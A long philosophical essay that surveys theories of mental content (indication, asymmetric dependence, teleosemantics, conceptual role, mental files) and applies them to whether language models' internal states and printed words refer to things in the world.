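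For Dretske, a petrol gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if its reading guarantees that there is. One of his reasons for requiring a probability of 1 was that information should survive being passed along. If 0.9 were enough, one signal could indicate a second with a probability of 0.91, and the second could indicate a fire with a probability of 0.91, but the probability of a fire given the first signal could be as low as 0.83. The first signal would then not carry the information that there is a fire, even though each link met the threshold.

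The connection also has to be lawful. If Ava's phone happens to ring whenever her neighbour's does, hers still carries no information about who is calling the neighbour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a compass indicates north but not the home of the polar bears, because no law of nature makes polar bears live in the north, even though they do. So a compass needle, which nobody thinks has a mind, already has something like aspectual shape.

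Indication has little aspectual shape. A galvanometer's needle indicates the current flowing between two points. By a law of nature, current flows only if there is a voltage difference between them, so the needle indicates the voltage difference too. But a person can know that a current is flowing without ever having heard of voltage. Ava's case is even harder for Dretske, because Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same thing, rather than two things connected by a law. Any state that indicates that Hesperus is above the horizon also indicates that Phosphorus is, and whatever indicates water indicates H2O.

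Indication also cannot be false. If a gauge shows petrol in an empty tank, it carries no information that there is petrol, not even false information. Dretske accepted this, saying that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so believing something must involve more than indicating it.

### The disjunction problem

Suppose we drop the demand for a guarantee and say that a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If both cats and crumpled paper cause this state, then on the causal theory it represents cats-or-crumpled-paper, and the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The problem also arises without any error.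 Mick's talk about his childhood dog may cause Scott to remember his own childhood cat, but Scott's thought is not about talk of dogs.

Dretske's first solution was that a brain structure acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information while a person is learning. If the structure later becomes active without carrying that information, the result is a false belief. This works only if the structure was never active in the wrong circumstances during learning, and Fodor doubted that this condition is often met. A child learning to recognise cats makes mistakes, and even a child who made none might have mistaken crumpled paper for a cat if some had blown past.

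Dretske later said that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and applied this to marine bacteria that cannot survive in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake, but the magnets' function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they are working perfectly. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of nearer causes could be what its state represents. Barry Loewer pointed out that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed by then.

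Fodor tried to solve the problem without appealing to learning or evolution. He published his solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On his account, crumpled paper can cause thoughts of cats only because cats do. If cats stopped causing these thoughts, paper that looks like a cat would stop too. But if the paper stopped causing them, perhaps because the person bought better glasses, cats would still cause them. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a mental symbol is about the cause that its other causes depend on in this way.

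This also gives the right answer for Scott, since talk of dogs reminds him of a cat through a symbol that cats already cause. One worry is that the theory might make thoughts of cats about light instead, because cats affect the brain only through light, sound and so on. If cat-like patterns of light stopped causing these thoughts, cats seen across the street would stop causing them too. Fodor could answer that no single pattern is necessary. A deeper worry is that he describes the dependence without explaining it, and the obvious explanation is that the symbol already means *cat*. The theory also applies only to an "intact" perceiver, which seems to mean one whose eyes and brain are working properly.

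Asymmetric dependence cannot distinguish Hesperus from Phosphorus, because both are Venus and whatever depends on one depends on the other. Fodor put the difference in the symbols instead. The mental symbol for H2O contains a symbol for hydrogen, so someone without the concept of hydrogen can want water but can't want H2O. This is a good account of that case, but it is less helpful with two simple names, since two different symbols can present an object under the same aspect.

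### What the frog sees

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so the function of a heart is to pump, and a heart that has stopped still has this function even though it isn't performing it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this a proper function, which is roughly what earlier things of the same kind did that explains why there are more of them now. In 1984 Millikan and David Papineau separately proposed that a state's content depends on functions of this sort, a view now called teleosemantics. The view is meant to explain error, since a state, like a heart, can fail to perform its function.

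Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, making it the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive in response are the consumers. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger. The slap need not be reliable, as long as it was right often enough for diving to be worthwhile. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys in Kenya, which run up trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps a monkey survive that predator.

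The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Its visual system produces a state, and its prey-catching system uses that state to aim the tongue. On Millikan's theory, the state represents frog food, because the prey-catching system helped earlier frogs only when there was food where they snapped. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has misrepresented the dirt as food.

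Karen Neander disagreed, arguing that natural selection can favour a response only to something the animal can detect, and a frog's eyes can't detect nutrition. Selection favoured a visual system that reacts to small, dark, moving things, so the state represents those things. The frog therefore makes no visual mistake about the dirt. It can still make others, since a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

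Fodor thought the disagreement showed that functions can't settle content. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at either was equally useful. The usual reply is that selection, like other causes, operates through some properties and not others, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. But this reply doesn't decide between Millikan and Neander, because the frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. The fly's look and its food value both helped to cause the selection. Papineau suggests that there may be no fact about which of the two a creature as simple as a frog represents.

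Paul Pietroski invented a case to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and no kimu ever sees anything as red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run eagerly towards it. Millikan accepts the consequence and argues that a state need not represent what causes it. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that these kimu see things as red.

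In one way this is a dispute about aspect, because the frog's fly is both a dark speck and a meal, and the theories differ over which the frog takes it to be. But the theories explain which objects and properties a state refers to, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they are generally not theories of modes of presentation. They can separate hearts from kidneys, which have different effects, but not water from H2O, because no animal has ever benefited from one without benefiting from the other. In a discussion on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan said that no account based on information or biological function picks out content as fine-grained as we take the content of our thoughts to be.

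### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history has no content. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys him as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman would have any thoughts. Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, for example, because he had never met them.

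Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, quotes Davidson's Swampman passage beside a similar one of her own from 1984. Davidson was concerned that Swampman has no history of learning, while Millikan put more weight on his lack of an evolutionary history. On her view, nothing in Swampman's head has the function of forming beliefs, so nothing there can perform that function well or badly, and "he thinks neither truly nor falsely".

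Most people find it hard to accept that none of Swampman's states is about anything. Everything that happens in Davidson's brain when he hears the word "fire" would also happen in Swampman's, and Swampman would leave a burning house just as quickly. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, a tomato will look red to him, and it is hard to see how it could if his states have no content. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious, because he thought consciousness depends on content. His view is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the intuition that Swampman is conscious as well as the intuition that his states are about things.

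The better defence is that intuitions about Swampman are not good evidence. People in 1700 might have called any clear, drinkable liquid "water", but they would have been wrong if its chemical structure differed from water's. Defenders of teleosemantics say that aboutness may also have a hidden nature, in its case a historical one. Biology already has kinds defined by their history. A failed kidney is still a kidney, and nothing counts as a dog unless other dogs produced it.

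Millikan adds that psychologists can generalise about people because people inherit their minds from common ancestors. What we know about people in general applies to Swampman only because he happens to match Davidson, who is a person. That explains why Swampman is not human, but it may not explain why he has no thoughts, since intelligent Martians would not share our ancestors either, though they would have ancestors of their own. Even if Swampman has no thoughts at first, he could begin to acquire them as soon as he began to learn, if learning can give states functions, as Dretske thought.

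### Useful and true

Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics confuses two kinds of success. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that biological functions concern survival and reproduction, which are practical matters, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and what it represents. If an animal flees whenever it hears a sound, Burge would say that it usually misrepresents its situation, because there is usually no danger. Fleeing may still be the best policy, since a needless run does little harm and missing a predator can be fatal. The animal's states would then be biologically successful but mostly false. Burge concludes that evolution favours states for what they lead an animal to do, and that representing accurately is not a biological function.

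In *The Function of Perception*, Graham agrees that accuracy does not in itself contribute to survival, but denies that a function must. The only capacity that contributes to survival and reproduction in itself is the capacity to survive and reproduce. Pumping blood doesn't, since it would achieve nothing in a body without working lungs. If pumping is the heart's function because of its effects, representing accurately can be vision's function for the same reason.

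Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, accepts that the animal's state can succeed in one way while failing in another, and explains this by saying that the state has two functions. Suppose a brain state tends to occur when there is a sudden change nearby, and comes to make the animal flee. If selection favours this, the state acquires the functions of causing the animal to flee and of indicating sudden changes. Both functions are biological, and the state can perform one without the other. Similarly, a temperature sensor acquires the function of indicating temperature when somebody builds it into a thermostat.

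Millikan's theory can also allow for useful falsehoods. On her view, a state's content is the condition that explains why responding to the state helped in the past, whether or not the response helps now. A beaver might slap its tail when there is no danger, and the others might dive just in time to avoid a falling branch. The slap would be false but useful. Burge is right that truth is not the same as usefulness, but that does not rule out explaining what makes a state true by what was once useful.

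### Two concepts of one planet

According to Block's *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998), a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. The clearest cases are logical words. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol AND. The symbol means *and* if a thinker who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept P AND Q, and a thinker who accepts P AND Q goes on to accept each of them. Nothing in the world needs to be called "and", and the thinker doesn't need to have a special feeling when using the symbol.

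This approach can easily explain Ava's two ways of thinking about Venus. If someone tells her that Hesperus is shining, she concludes that it is evening and looks west, but if they tell her that Phosphorus is shining, she concludes that it is nearly dawn and looks east. If she reads that Hesperus has no moon, she doesn't infer that Phosphorus has none. Her two concepts refer to the same planet but have different conceptual roles, and a creature with no experiences could have concepts that differed in the same way. The man who wants water but not H2O also has two concepts with different roles.

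Searle would say that these inferences are only more symbols, which somebody could interpret in other ways. He would be partly right. The difference in role shows that Ava has two ways of thinking, but not that they are ways of thinking about Venus. Mendelovici and Bourget showed, by exchanging planets, that the inferences could stay the same while every symbol stood for something else.

For that reason, conceptual role by itself can't explain error. If Ava concludes that Hesperus has a moon, her conclusion is false because Venus has no moon, but her inferences alone don't connect the conclusion to Venus. *The Components of Content* (1995) makes the point with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps only looks like water. A person on Twin Earth makes the same inferences about what they call "water" as a person here, but is thinking about a different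 liquid.

*Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* argues that the role an expression plays in a complete system of expressions is what matters to how the system itself understands language. That may be so, but judging whether the system is right about Venus also requires facts about the planet.

Another objection is that conceptual role makes content too unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* sets out the usual argument:

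1. Some of the inferences involving an expression are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all the inferences involving an expression are part of its meaning.

Suppose Ava thinks that Hesperus has a moon and her neighbour thinks it has none. They draw different inferences, so by this argument they mean different things by "Hesperus" and are not disagreeing, although they seem to be. It would also follow that when Ava changes her mind, she replaces her old belief with one about a different subject rather than correcting it.

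Atomists such as Fodor reject the first step. Others reject the second and say that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" belongs to the meaning of "bachelor" but the inference to "untidy" doesn't. They need a principled line between inferences that fix a meaning and those that merely express a belief, and Quine argued that there isn't one. A third option is to accept the conclusion and say that people's contents are similar enough for communication. But to count the inferences two people share, we first have to know that those inferences are about the same things.

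This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks conceptual role is the whole of content, but a lesser one for the explanation of aspect. To explain why Ava accepts one thought and doubts another, we need only the difference between their roles this evening. We don't have to decide whether either thought is exactly the same as one she had last year.

### Files and factors

One way to combine a connection to the world with a role in thought is to suppose that people keep mental files, an idea that the French philosopher François Recanati has developed. A mental file is a store of information that the thinker treats as being about one thing. What the file is about depends on where its information comes from, not on whether the information is correct. Ava opened a file when she first saw the evening star, Hesperus, which is Venus. She adds to the file when she sees Venus again, so it is a file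 on Venus even if it contains the false information that Hesperus has a moon.

Ava has a second file on Venus under the name "Phosphorus". She can combine information only when it is in the same file, so she doesn't infer that Phosphorus has Hesperus's features. When she learns that they are one planet, she can link or merge the files. Kripke's Peter has two files labelled "Paderewski". Someone who knows only that Feynman and Gell-Mann were leading physicists has two files containing the same description, so they can sensibly wonder whether these were two men. Piccinini likewise holds that swapping names can change the truth of a belief report because different representations can have the same content.

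Files also reduce the problem of instability, because a file can survive a change in its contents. But if aspects are just files, someone with two files that contain the same information thinks of one thing under two aspects, and it is hard to say what the two aspects are. A file theorist may reply that the aspects differ in how the thinker keeps track of the object, by sight in one case and by hearsay in the other.

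*Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block 1986) defends a two-factor theory, on which content has one component inside the head and another that connects it with the world. The internal component, conceptual role, explains what Ava will infer and do. The external component, which might be causal or historical, explains what she is thinking about and so whether she is right. Ava's two concepts have the same reference but different roles. People on Twin Earth refer to something different from people on Earth, even though their concepts play the same role.

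Fodor and Lepore have asked what keeps the two factors together. If they are independent, a thought could have the role of a thought about prime numbers but be true if and only if water is wet. A defender can answer that they are not wholly independent, because conceptual role includes perception and action. A symbol that people apply when they see rain and use when they want a drink is likely to have the right sort of connection with water. This makes such a mismatch improbable in a working mind, though perhaps not impossible.

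Mendelovici and Bourget could still object, as they did to Piccinini, that these theories explain something that merely resembles aboutness. They allow that the two may be the same thing, but think this needs an argument. The explanation of Ava's inferences provides at least part of that argument, because it accounts for something that those who think aboutness requires consciousness said only experience could explain.

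### What a trained network could have

None of these conditions includes experience, and a network could meet several of them. Indication is the easiest to meet. If a unit becomes active when, and only when, the text is in French, its activity indicates that the text is in French.

Training might also give the unit a function. Many teleosemantic theorists count learning as a kind of selection, so a function need not take generations to arise. If training strengthened the unit because its response to French led to better predictions, the unit would have the function of responding to French, and responding to a line of Catalan would be a mistake. Someone could object that training adjusts a network in small steps and doesn't choose between rival versions of it, or that the function derives from the people who decided what to reward. But those people may never have thought about this unit, just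 as a breeder who chooses the tamest foxes may never have thought about the hormones that make them tame.

On these theories, a network's history matters, as Swampman's does. A network whose weights arose by chance would have no functions, even if its weights were identical to those of a trained network. A downloaded copy of the trained network is different, because its weights result from the training.

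A network could also meet the requirements of conceptual role if it drew different conclusions from "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" and began to combine them once it had the information that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. It could keep separate files in the same sense. But none of this would connect either name with Venus. A robot with a camera might have states that Venus regularly causes and that training has shaped to track it. A network that learns only from text receives no light from Venus, so any connection it has with the planet must come through the people who wrote the text.

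## Reference in the output of language models

When a language model prints "Hesperus is bright tonight", we can ask whether the word "Hesperus" refers to Venus and whether the model does. Kripke drew a similar distinction for people. If Ava points at an aeroplane's light and says "Hesperus is low tonight", her word refers to Venus, because that is what the name stands for in English, but in a sense she is referring to the light. Philosophers call what the word stands for its semantic reference, and what the speaker has in mind the speaker's reference.

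A printed word can refer to something even if the machine that printed it does not. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page about Shakespeare that falls out of a book and into a faulty photocopier. The name on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody would say the photocopier was referring to him. So a model's words might refer to things even if the model has no thoughts, and most of the arguments about reference in language models are about the words rather than the thoughts.

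### Learning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They used "form" for such things as marks and sounds, and "meaning" for a relation between these and something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might learn to imitate them perfectly, but it could not connect the word "coconut" with coconuts because it has never been on land.

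*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly objects that a model finds patterns in how people describe the world, not in the world itself. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

One reply appeals to conceptual role. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that people don't perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks either, and that a model can learn the relations among such concepts from text. Such relations may explain part of meaning well, but as the exchange of Venus and Mars showed, relations among words don't explain how "Hesperus" refers to Venus.

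Many current models learn from images as well as text. Images help with a word like "coconut", but not with "Aristotle", because there are no photographs of him. Bender and Koller's argument is about whether a model could *learn* what its words stand for, but a word may refer to something even if the person using it doesn't know what that is.

### Luke and the ants

According to semantic externalism, what a word or thought refers to depends partly on causal and social history outside the speaker's head. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) uses this view to answer the argument from form. Suppose that Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a one-sentence article that wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, and texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

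Luke has said something false about Peano. If the name in his message referred to whoever best fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. The name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from people who had picked it up from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. If some ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked just like Luke's sentence, the trail wouldn't be about Peano, because no such chain would lead to it.

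What a word refers to can also depend on experts. Hilary Putnam, another founder of externalism, observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

A model that learned from the same article as Luke would, like him, have had no contact with Peano. But the names in that article already had a history of use, so the text was not mere form. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community that uses "Peano" for Peano. They don't claim to have settled whether it belongs, but they think a model's ordinary-looking conversation counts in its favour.

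They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If he somehow learns to use the screen competently and writes about Peano, most people would say that his words refer to Peano. The example is a good answer to the claim that isolation makes reference impossible. But Izzy is a person and presumably means something by what he writes, so the example doesn't show that a model's words refer too.

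### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke thought that hearing a name from other people is not enough to borrow its reference. Someone who hears people talk about the emperor Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about him. Kripke said the hearer must also intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Philosophers call this a deferential intention.

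If models have no intentions, a condition that requires one seems to exclude them. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding, since children refer to people without ever having thought about reference or linguistic communities. At most, the speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word as others do. They leave open whether a model could have one.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they print refer anyway. He separates learning a name from using it afterwards. People who already know the name "Obama" mostly use it automatically, so their later uses require only that they don't intend to depart from the usual reference, a condition that a system with no intentions trivially meets.

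Learning a name is different, because something has to connect the learner's later uses to other people's earlier ones. In people, an intention to defer to earlier usage does this. Koch thinks training does it in a model, by making the model use words as the writers of its training text did. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude people who knowingly depart from earlier usage, and Koch thinks the way developers build models also rules out such departures.

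That last claim is too strong. If a user asks for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, the model will use the name for the aardvark. This needn't refute Koch, because human writers also reuse existing names for new characters, and the model has learned that practice from them. But it means that training can't simply attach each name to one bearer. Something in each conversation has to determine whether "Napoleon" continues the chain that leads to the emperor.

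In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green considers the appeal to a causal theory of reference needlessly controversial. Koch has since defended that appeal. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication. It still accepts that a model's sentences can be true or false, and connects this with the intentions behind the model's design.

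One reason to think that the chains do run through models is that a pupil who first meets the name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer can go on to ask a teacher when Peano was born. A sceptic may object that the chatbot passed on only a string of letters, and that the pupil supplied the rest by intending to use the name as other people do. But a photocopied textbook also passes on only letters, and we still say that its names refer.

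If models pass on words, they may also change them. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's use of language changes once it includes model outputs. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it, so its reference can shift when that source does. On such a view, if models repeated a mistake often enough, they could give a name a new bearer.

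### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that intentions matter even more than Kripke's condition suggests. Their argument is short:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have such attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

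Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees an object in a window, mistakes it for an animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a bat used in sports. Everyone else can see this, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, Sita's intention helped to determine what "bat" meant, even though nobody who heard her would have guessed that intention.

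Many other words depend on the speaker in this way. If someone says "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman might have been wearing the glasses, and either might own them. If someone says that five-year-old Malik is tall, they probably mean tall for his age.

These examples don't cover words that seem to have only one meaning, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give words their meanings, but a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. She needn't think about conventions to have this intention.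 Sita's intention is implicit, and consists in the fact that her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

The examples show that intentions can determine which of its meanings a word has, but not that a word has no meaning without them. If no one's intention settles which kind of bat a sentence is about, we might call the sentence ambiguous rather than meaningless. Externalists can also say that a word's history connects it with one set of conventions. If a model prints "boot" while continuing a conversation about British cars, the earlier sentences give us a reason to interpret the word as British English, whatever the model intends.

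To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe how models work. Tokens often don't match the meaningful parts of words. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024), for instance, GPT-4 divides "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think nothing in the network's vectors indicates that they stand for words. When Sita explains how to get to New York University by subway, she draws on beliefs about trains and stations. A model, they say, has stored only how likely tokens are to occur together.

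The blogger anotherpanacea objects in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. This is right, and it shows that we can't rule out intentions in models just by describing their machinery. It doesn't show that models have intentions, which is a more general question about belief and agency.

### Does "bat" always get the same vector?

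Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make the checkable claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. If so, a state involving that vector couldn't determine which kind of bat the word was about, even if it caused the model to print "bat".

This is true of the vector that the model looks up when it first receives the token. It was also true of earlier word-embedding models. Millière and Buckner explain that these gave "bank" one fixed vector for both the side of a river and the financial institution, and list this among the models' limitations. Current models use a mechanism called self-attention to adjust each token's vector to its context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which such a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". So the claim is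 false of the later layers, which determine what the model prints.

The vector for "bat" differs even between two sentences about cricket, so a difference between vectors does not by itself show a difference in meaning. Translation is better evidence. In French the animal is a *chauve-souris* and the equipment is a *batte*. A model that correctly translates both "The bat flew out of the cave" and "He dropped the bat and ran" must distinguish the two meanings somewhere between input and output.

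Context can't always settle what a word means. If a text begins "A bat is stuck in the window", the vector for "bat" can't reflect anything that comes later, and a human reader wouldn't know which kind of bat it was either. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about what "bat" means even when a model has just been asked whether any mammals can fly, and answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. In this case the question comes first, so it can affect every vector in the answer.

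The mistake also weakens one of their replies to externalists. They suggest that if a famous boxer is the main source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", the name will refer to the boxer even when the model is telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score. This would follow if the name had only one vector and nothing else mattered. But the conversation contains the customer's details, and the model's later vectors for the name depend on them.

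Part of their argument still stands after this correction. Any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations, however the vectors vary with context. But that is a problem for any theory on which reference depends only on what is inside the head or the machine. Externalists never expected the vectors alone to fix what the words refer to.

### What training could select for

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, want to know how a model's internal states could be about the world, and not only how its printed words could. They reject the idea that this requires senses, but also the idea that relations among words are enough. As Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, reports, they propose two conditions that come from teleosemantics:

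- The state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to things in the world.
- The state must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

A model could meet the first condition through text. The location of Paris affected what people wrote about it, and what they wrote affected the model's weights. The second condition is harder to meet. Training on text strengthens a state if it helps to predict the next token, whether or not the text is true. If an article says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, training rewards the model for predicting that false sentence. So the state's function might only be to help predict text.

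For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière give a large role to later training with human feedback. Lederman and Mahowald describe them as thinking that people who score a model's answers apply a standard of truth, and so connect the model's use of words with the world. If raters prefer correct answers about Paris, and training strengthens a state because it helped produce those answers, that state could acquire the function of carrying information about Paris.

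This raises a difficulty like that of the frog and the fly. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. When those beliefs are true, either the belief or the truth could explain why training favoured the state, so the state's function might be to indicate what raters will accept rather than what is true. Automatic checks avoid this problem in some subjects. If training rewards a model when its program passes a test, the reward depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it.

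Lederman and Mahowald object that models trained without human feedback also produce text that seems meaningful. The objection is fair as applied to the text, but a model's words and its internal states may get their aboutness in different ways. The word "Paris" in a model's output might inherit its reference from earlier writers even if nothing inside the model had the function of carrying information about the city.

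Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also asks what makes language meaningful. It draws on Millikan, who applies her notion of proper function to words as well as to mental states. On her view, people keep using a word because earlier uses helped speakers and hearers, for example by letting them exchange information about Paris. A new use has the same function because it reproduces the earlier ones, whatever the speaker had in mind. A model's use of "Paris" also reproduces earlier uses, through its training.

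Grindrod concludes that a model's outputs may be meaningful without communicative intentions, which may be only "one route to meaning". He admits that much remains to be worked out. Theories that don't appeal to the speaker's intentions often rely on context instead, and a model may have little access to the relevant parts. For example, a word such as "that" may refer to whatever a speaker is pointing at, and a text-only model can't point.

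### How a new sentence can inherit its meaning

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have said without expressing thoughts of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. It implies that a model's words have only derivative meaning, which comes from words written by someone with beliefs and intentions. In Searle's terms, even the author's words have only derived intentionality, so a copy is one step further from the author's thoughts.

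Photocopies fit this view easily, but language models produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with n-gram models, a much simpler kind of language model. An n-gram model generates each word based on which words followed the previous *n* − 1 words in its source text.

When *n* is 1, the model ignores the previous words, so we can picture it as picking words at random from the source text and copying them. If it copies "Shakespeare" from a biography, that word refers to the poet, just as it would on a photocopy. Most of the strings it produces are gibberish. Very rarely, it will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald don't count this as a meaningful sentence, because only luck put those words together.

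When *n* is 1,000, the model in effect copies long passages, so its sentences are meaningful too. It is less clear whether its sentences are meaningful when *n* is 2 or 3. A model with *n* set to 2 might print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". Only the word "wrote" connects "plays" to "Shakespeare", and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that longer sentences made this way are meaningful.

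A new sentence therefore needs words that inherit their reference and something that combines them into a meaningful whole. A program that takes a sentence from a book and replaces each name with another at random might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program preserved the structure of a meaningful sentence. Preserving grammar is not always enough, though, since nobody can understand the grammatical sentence "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail".

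Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text almost always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish. If so, the new sentences a model produces can be meaningful even if the model has no mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has a meaning only because the copier preserves what the author wrote, and that a model is sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same sentences.

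That is true, but the imaginary community would understand its own texts, so the example changes what the texts mean, not whether they are intelligible. A photocopier would also print the same marks whether the original was in English or English*, and photocopies still have meaning.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald then describe a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But it is very unlikely that anyone in the training text called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the name almost certainly didn't inherit its reference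 from there.

In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and uses the names to describe it. Lederman and Mahowald expected that models could do this but didn't test it systematically. A more familiar example comes from programming, when a model writes a new function, names it, and calls it by that name fifty lines later. Nobody had referred to that function before, because it didn't exist.

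A bibliotechnist might look for a person whose intentions could give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who gave feedback in training.** Models without such training could probably complete the tasks too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot, and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
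- **The user.** Suppose that a random process happened to produce the instruction about the historical person. The name in the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything.
- **The reader.** This is the most promising suggestion, but readers can also understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand, and that sentence means nothing.

The objection about the developers is the weakest of these. A digital camera that labels a new photograph "0042" has given a new name to a new thing, and the label seems to refer to the photograph because of how people designed the camera. It might still refer to the photograph if somebody bought the camera only to use it as a light meter. So new reference doesn't always require a mind. The range of cases is harder to explain this way. The camera follows one naming rule that somebody chose, while a model can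 name a function, part of a picture or a disguised revolutionary without anyone having written a rule for each.

Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to say that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explains what the model wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions. If interpretationism is true, the success of such explanations is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, and therefore that they can refer as speakers do.

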